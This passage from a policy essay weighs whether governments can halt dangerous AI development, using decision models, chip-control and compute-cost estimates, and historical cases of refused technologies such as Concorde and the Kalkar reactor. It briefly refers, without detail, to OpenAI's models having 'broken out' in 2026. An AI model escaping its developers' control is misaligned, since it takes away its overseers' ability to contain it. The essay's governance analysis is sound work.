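If L is 0.8 or higher, waiting is no better than building now, even if the government is certain to learn the truth. The table also shows the value of keeping the choice open. If q is 0.5, reducing L from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the value of waiting from 4 to 4.75, so measures that achieve this are worth up to 0.75 to the government.

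The example favors building, since many supporters of a prohibition would put the loss far above 50. If it exceeded 90, building now would have a negative value, and the government should refuse until it learned that the capability was safe. Lock-in would then be a disaster in itself, because it would commit everyone to a gamble with a negative expected value.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a more general version of the problem. In their model, people learn about a technology by waiting and by scaling it up, but scaling cannot be reversed. The firm that controls the scaling is more willing to take risks than society is, and may know more than the regulator. Their solution is a cap that rises over time as the regulator learns. The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids the firm to go faster. Below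 the cap, the firm can do as it likes without penalty.

They prove that this cap gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm's knowledge and appetite for risk, within the model's assumptions. The intuition is that a firm this keen to proceed will hold back only if it sees value in waiting, and then society also gains from the caution. They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the cap is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would always want to keep. A fixed ban can fail that test if good news arrives and everyone knows the regulator will want to relax it.

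Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling. Their point about learning is fair, since some of what researchers know about dangerous behaviour comes from models that the pause would have delayed. The lack of significant harm is a weaker argument, because a gamble with a 90 percent chance of success usually succeeds even if it was a bad one to take. They also wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models broke out.

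Their model has one regulator that can enforce its cap and no rival country, so it has no equivalent of L. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) supplies this missing part. It lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and classifies five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. The nearly irreversible ones include better training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. The reversible ones include companies' political influence and governments' refusal to accept inspections. Much of what makes a halt impossible today could therefore change after an election or a frightening accident, but by then the technical means of enforcing a halt might be gone.

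Building a dangerous model creates a risk even if its developer never releases it. Training might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the model takes only a few. The largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A company that deleted a model could not prove to a foreign government that no copy remained. This is a strong argument against building first and deciding about deployment later.

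Barnett recommends tracking chips, fitting new ones with devices that report their location, keeping chip production concentrated, and requiring companies to disclose what their models can do. He expects these steps to cost relatively little, and they would also help a government that only wanted to slow AI down. But he concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he advises acting early. That advice is hard to prove wrong, because the point of no return could always still lie ahead. It is more convincing for cheap measures such as chip tracking than for a halt.

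Current figures suggest that L is high for anyone who waits alone. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cyberattack skills at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). On that estimate, abilities like those of the model Anthropic withheld in April would have been available to download by about November, and a model can't be recalled once it has been downloaded.

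Falling costs make it easier to run such models and to train new ones. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about thirteenfold a year. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today, developers could train an equally capable one within the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 after about four years at the slow rate, or just over one year at the fast rate. The ban on research is meant to stop that decline. Without the ban, the treaty would soon need lower limits.

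Controlling chips looks like the most promising way to enforce a halt, because most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. But smuggling continues, and the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast. A halt would depend on keeping the number of untracked chips low, since even a small share of a very large stock could be enough to train a dangerous model.

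L is probably above 0.8 for a one-year wait by one company or by the United States alone. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up six months into an American pause, and the gap now looks shorter. They thought another country might take a couple of years to catch up if the United States and China agreed to pause, even without worldwide enforcement. Both estimates are for reaching today's frontier, and superintelligence could take longer. Companies behind the frontier may also slow down when they have nobody to copy. If a joint one-year wait lowered L to 0.5, it would be worthwhile in the example as long as q exceeded 0.4. It is unclear whether researchers could learn that much in a year without training stronger models.

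## What the cases share, where they differ and what follows for AI oversight

Legislatures refused several technologies long before anyone asked them to halt superintelligence. The table shows how those cases and today's AI bodies compare on the five questions. The answers are rough judgements, and a few could reasonably be reversed.

| Case | May it ask whether to build? | Was refusal worked out as fully as building? | Before lock-in? | Independent and well informed? | Could someone act on a "no"? | Outcome |
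|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Yes | No, but ordinary jets existed | Yes | Partly: the White House withheld a key report | Congress | Congress refused to build it |
| Missile defence, 1984–88 | For deployment, not research | Nearly, but without costs | Yes | Mostly: the Pentagon withheld chapters | Congress | Research continued, no deployment of the first phase |
| German energy inquiry, 1979–80 | Yes, by written mandate | Yes, but without costs | Partly | Both sides took part | Bundestag | Bundestag postponed the choice |
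| Kalkar reactor, 1982 | Only whether it was safe | No | No | Both sides, some with ties to the breeder | Bundestag, later the state | Commission approved it, state and funders stopped it |
| Danish panels, 1987–89 | Yes | Little sign of it | Yes | Independent, but reliant on experts | Parliament | No money for gene technology on animals, almost no irradiated food |
| Swiss modified crops, since 1999 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Voters and parliament | No commercial growing since 2005 |
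| Dutch protein foods, 1990s | No | No | Yes | No: developers took part | Only the developers | Developers changed their products |
| Rotterdam harbour, 1996 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly: many officials stayed away | Government | Government decided to build |
| British balloon test, 2011–12 | No | No | Yes | Mostly | The funder | The team cancelled it |
| AI testing institutes | Nothing forbids it | No | Rarely: the models exist | Independent, but reliant on companies | Nobody | Tests and advice |
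| EU AI Act | For uses and sales | No | For most banned uses | Yes, with legal access | Commission and national authorities, within the EU | Banned uses, no known withdrawal of a model |
| California and New York laws | No | No | Partly | Reliant on developers' reports | Nobody | Duties to report |
| AI companies' thresholds | Yes | No | In principle | No | The company, which can change its rules | Short pauses and restricted releases |
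| Draft superintelligence agreement, 2025 | Yes, but it assumes the answer | Yes, more fully than building | Uncertain | Independent of developers, committed to a halt | Nobody yet | No government has adopted it |

### Who managed to refuse

In the clearest refusals, the people who said no already controlled the money or the permission. Congress paid for the airliner, the Danish parliament paid for the research programme, and Swiss voters could amend the constitution. Such control is necessary almost by definition, but it is not sufficient. The Dutch government could have refused the harbour but chose to build it, and the Bundestag reserved the right to stop the Kalkar reactor but later gave that right up.

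What happens when nobody acts seems to matter more. The airliner project would end unless Congress voted for more money. A state government could block Kalkar for years by not signing permits. The Swiss moratorium is the exception, because it lapses unless parliament renews it. AI developers are in a much better position than any of these promoters were, because in most places they may train a model unless somebody finds a legal reason to stop them.

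In two cases, work stopped although no public authority had refused it. The British team gave up its balloon test and OpenAI paused its training, but both decisions were narrow.

The cases only partly support the idea that a worked-out alternative matters more than a warning. Germany had the most detailed alternative, and the Bundestag still let Kalkar go ahead. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) described a policy of not deploying missile defences, and Congress mostly just trimmed the budget. Nobody wrote a plan for life without supersonic airliners or irradiated food, because people already had slower aircraft and refrigerators. Refusal is easy when people already use an alternative, but it is less clear that a report describing one makes refusal easy, at least quickly. Such a report may be more useful after a refusal, when deciding what should replace the technology. Germany neglected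 that decision when it closed its reactors.

No assessor in the table stopped anything alone, and most had no power to. The British panel came closest, by causing a delay that the project could not accommodate. Counting refusals is therefore a poor test of an assessor. A fairer test is whether a decision-maker who wanted to say no could find a usable case for it in the assessor's work.

### Do renewal dates make a halt last?

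The idea that halts with renewal dates last is based mainly on the Swiss case. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) sorts twelve moratoria, from whaling to human cloning, by purpose. Some give people time to study and manage a risk, some mark a position in a conflict of principle, and some help negotiators reach a bargain.

Nuclear testing, one of their subjects, is a counterexample. In 1958 the United States offered to suspend its tests for a year at a time if the Soviet Union did the same. The halt lasted less than three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. It exploded the largest bomb in history the following month. The moratorium on commercial whaling has no end date and has lasted since the 1980s, so an end date alone doesn't explain much about why a moratorium lasts.

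How much people had to give up probably explains more. *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page by Switzerland's biosafety committee (SECB), notes that the Swiss halt doesn't cover the sale of modified food, and the authorities have approved one kind of soya and three of maize. Swiss voters therefore gave up very little, and mostly on behalf of farmers who didn't want the seeds.

The purpose of the Swiss halt also changed over time. In *GMO-free agriculture* (2009), the Swiss Federal Council asked for three more years to allow time for scientific work, which is a risk-management reason. Later extensions had more to do with principle and the market.

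### Closing the assessor

Governments closed the assessment bodies of the United States, Denmark and Flanders, and American missile defence research outlived the OTA by decades. Closing an assessment body has little economic effect. The OTA's final budget was less than a hundredth of what Congress gave missile defence in 1986, and no region lost a factory when the office closed. But governments also cancelled the airliner and the breeder reactor, while the German, Swiss and Dutch assessment bodies have survived. The cases therefore suggest that an assessment body is easier to close than a technology programme if nobody uses its work, but not that this is true of assessment bodies in general.

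### What the catalogues of restraint add

These cases are a biased sample. They come from rich democracies with good records, and they over-represent disputes in which somebody carried out an assessment. Among the older cases, only the airliner and missile defence involved serious rivalry between states. Two collections of other cases provide a rough check.

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas surveyed technologies that states and others held back from. He lists ten groups of deliberately abandoned projects, and at least six concern weapons or warfare. They include radiological "death dust", Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or started. So rivals sometimes decide not to build weapons. His longlist has about 160 candidates, but he says many need much more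 investigation, and his ratings of how well they transfer to advanced AI are subjective.

His examples also vary in quality. He credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. But the American cloud-seeding operation stopped in 1972, about five years before governments agreed on the treaty against such warfare, so press exposure probably did more to end it. He lists Project West Ford, a plan to put half a billion copper needles in orbit for radio communication, as abandoned, but the United States launched the needles in 1963 and gave up the idea only afterwards. He also lists space-based interceptors, which are back in American plans.

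Restraint in the military cases often came from cost, doubts that the weapon would work, or the existence of another weapon that did the same job. In other cases, it came from bureaucratic infighting or diplomatic haggling. According to the Verfassungsblog essay, people in a few cases seem to have acted on worries about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. That is encouraging, but a country that already has thousands of smaller bombs can easily give up a ten-gigaton one.

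AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, used a stricter definition: somebody could have gained a lot from a technology and held back because of harm to others. Its researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing (*Resisted Technological Temptations Project*), a method that will turn up famous cases and miss obscure ones. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that they investigated, which are climate engineering, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. None of the three was mainly a contest between states, and of eleven further cases that they had not investigated, only the entry for "various weapons" plainly was.

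Scientists' disapproval, public opposition and regulation drove those three cases. Disapproval among scientists can be fragile. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports that after somebody prominent broke the taboo on climate engineering, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years. The same essay gives the best reason to doubt all three cases: it's hard to say who was tempted to pursue the technology. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everybody who breathes it, but a utility can't charge them for it, whereas an AI company can charge its customers.

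The catalogues of refusals probably understate how common restraint is, because projects that nobody built leave few records and historians tend to assume that they would never have worked. But the catalogues also leave out failed attempts at refusal, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. Many entries also describe one country holding back while others went ahead.

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation can stop one industry for about fifty years while the rest of society carries on, without a global police state. Its main example is American nuclear power, which supposedly gained no new plants from 1978 to 2023. The essay admits that these dates are not quite fair, because one reactor begun in 1973 was finished in 2016. France and China also built many reactors in the meantime. The essay's more useful point is that preventing innovation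 is much easier than preventing the spread of something that already exists, because innovation depends on a few places with the right people and capital, while copying requires only a design and a reason to copy it.

Together, the catalogues make refusal look less rare than the table does, but not much easier. Rivals mostly gave up weapons that looked expensive, redundant or useless, and few people in Washington or Beijing see AI that way.

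### Where AI differs

Maas names three features that seem to have helped past restraint: a long development path with no profitable product along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. He finds them absent or weaker in AI. These differences affect some of the lessons for AI.

Congress could stop the airliner simply by not paying for it. That lesson applies less to companies that pay for their own AI training runs, because no legislature votes on their budgets. The Kalkar reactor is a better model for these companies because its builders needed permits as well as money, but someone would first have to create a similar permit for AI.

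The lesson that a small, independent group can check the promoters' claims applies less well to AI, because companies can keep their models secret. Garwin could testify against the airliner from public information, because anyone who knows the physics can estimate how loud an aircraft will be. Carter could do much the same for lasers in space. An outside physicist has no comparable way to calculate what an unreleased model can do. Barnett warns that without a duty to disclose, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

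The Kalkar reactor was refused after it was built, and the refusal still worked. That is less reassuring for AI, because anyone who gets hold of a finished model can copy it, whereas a reactor stays where it is. The research organisation RAND compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and stressed that governments have to treat physical and non-physical things very differently. Encryption is the worrying precedent. The United States classed it as a munition until 1996, as Scher and colleagues note, but by then anyone with a modem could get strong encryption software. Nearly every serious plan for a halt concentrates on the chips used to train AI because they are physical.

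International rivalry weakens both the airliner and the Swiss crops as precedents. The United States would have lost sales and some pride if Concorde had succeeded, but a government may fear losing a war if a rival's AI succeeds. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them discuss the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, at least partly because it seemed likely to cement American dominance. On one reading in the review, states agreed on the later non-proliferation treaty only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted fewer nuclear rivals.

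The draft superintelligence agreement shares some of this problem. It might suit the two countries that would control it, but it would freeze every other country's position, and India or France could object much as Moscow did. More hopefully, Hatz also finds that great powers discussed radical proposals quite seriously between 1944 and 1951 because the bomb had shocked them. An AI disaster might make governments similarly open to such proposals, though probably not for long.

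The last difference is that AI developers train a model to be generally better and then find out what it can do, whereas the other technologies were separate projects. Somebody decided to build a supersonic airliner, and a Danish panel could accept engineered mice for cancer research while rejecting engineered pets. An unreleased model helped produce the encryption findings of 2026 without anyone having to order them. This weakens the lesson that an assessor should ask early whether to build a capability, since the capability may have no name yet. It also weakens constructive assessment, which needs a proposed use that people can discuss. An AI assessor would have to ask about a whole training run and everything it might produce.

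### Designing a body that could say no

The simplest reform is a written duty to report on the option of not building, like the one the Bundestag gave its 1979 commission, so that nobody needs the courage to raise the subject. A legislature could require its AI assessor to explain in every major report what would happen if nobody built the system. This has two drawbacks. Companies may share less with a body that must always write the case against them, and officials could satisfy the duty with a paragraph of boilerplate.

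To prevent that, the body would need to prepare a no-build plan to the same standard as the plan for building. The German paths and the OTA's 1985 policy of non-deployment are decent examples, except that they leave out costs. For AI, the plan would cover which research stops, which existing models people keep using, what hospitals and businesses lose, how inspectors check compliance, and what the government does if a rival continues.

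Material for such a plan already exists, though not all in one place. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) even outline a "Last-minute Wake-up" plan for leaders who do nothing until AI has caused substantial harm. The plan deals with the immediate emergency and then sets up worldwide monitoring of computing power. Because the three researchers favour restraint, an official body would have to test their assumptions and add an economic analysis.

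This would take a long time, and an AI report that took as long as the OTA's did would describe models nobody uses any more. Keeping one standing plan and revising it every few months would be faster, but it would need permanent staff and access to secrets. A government can plan for a halt without wanting one, just as defence ministries plan for wars they hope to avoid, but politicians will often hear critics say otherwise.

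Gates before large training runs would move the decision to a point where refusal can still work. The British balloon test is the main warning for their design, because its gate came late and produced an ambiguous verdict. The criteria for an AI gate should be published before a developer commits money to the run, and the result should be either go or stop.

Choosing the trigger is harder. Computing is easy to measure, but some of the strongest models of 2026 fell below California's threshold. The Royal Society (2018) made a related objection during the United Nations talks on gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. It said that calls for moratoria often focus on new techniques instead of their outcomes. That criticism is fair in biology, where people can often describe the outcome in advance. They often can't with AI, so a crude trigger based on computing may be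 the best available, with further checks during the training run as abilities appear. Barnett suggests placing resident inspectors inside the companies, like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The obvious drawback of gates is delay. If Chinese developers are about three months behind the best closed models, a thirty-day review uses up a third of the lead, unless China has gates too. A less obvious drawback is overcaution. AI Impacts observes about vaccine trials that people blame regulators for approving something that goes badly and hardly ever for refusing something that would have gone well. A gatekeeper in that position will refuse too much even without an ideological motive. Requiring it to publish an estimate of the harm from each refusal, including lost medical benefits, would correct some of this.

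Refusals should also expire. The Swiss parliament has had to defend its halt in public every few years, which is rare for a ban. An expiry date also reassures people who fear that a temporary measure will become permanent, but only to a degree, since Swiss seed companies have seen the halt extended repeatedly. The law should therefore specify what evidence would end the halt and who judges it. Each expiry date brings a risk that waning political support or effective lobbying could end a refusal that still made sense, and with AI there may be no way to resume it. For the most dangerous capabilities, it would be safer to fix the review date but continue the halt until legislators vote to lift it.

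The assessor should write the case for and against a training run, and a minister or regulator should decide. The American panel argued for separating advice from decision in 1969, and the British funder's awkward position in judging its own project suggests the same. The drawback is that the decider can ignore the advice. A legal duty to reply in public, with reasons, would go a little further than ARIA's arrangement with its oversight committee. It would be a small burden and would make a good argument awkward to ignore, though the decider could still ignore it.

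Finally, the body needs legislators who would miss it if it closed, which the OTA lacked. A legislature could require an assessment before it votes on any large AI subsidy, procurement or licensing law, much as Congress requires cost estimates for its bills. It could also let ordinary members request work, as the 2023 American bill proposed. Some requests would be silly or partisan traps, and staff who depend on members' goodwill may soften their conclusions. There is no neat solution to this last problem, because the office needs enough support to stay open but will find it hard to recommend stopping anything if it tries to please everybody.

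### The fear of capture

Opponents of technology might take over such a body. People who worry about AI are more likely to apply for a job writing plans to stop it, and Warner made a similar complaint about the OTA's missile defence panel. Promoters might take it over too. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) found that the participants in a US Senate subcommittee's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

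Promoters are more likely than opponents to capture an advisory body. They have more money, employ most of the people who understand the systems, and can offer an underpaid analyst a much better job. Their influence is also harder to see, because it keeps awkward studies from being started. A body captured by opponents publishes pessimistic reports, which a legislature can read, criticise and set aside. The written duty to examine refusal is useful mainly because it makes a missing study easy to notice.

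Capture by opponents would be much more serious for a body that can block systems, because opponents could then hold up useful ones for years. That is another reason to keep the assessor out of the decision and to let developers appeal.

The rival risk studies of the Kalkar reactor suggest a safeguard that an AI body could adopt. One team would make the best case for a training run and another the best case against it, with equal money and equal access to the model. The body should publish both cases, along with any dissent, and bar staff for a year or two afterwards from working for the companies they assess. Two teams cost nearly twice as much as one, and the job restriction will put off some good candidates. The law also has to require equal access, because companies will otherwise choose critics who go easy on them.
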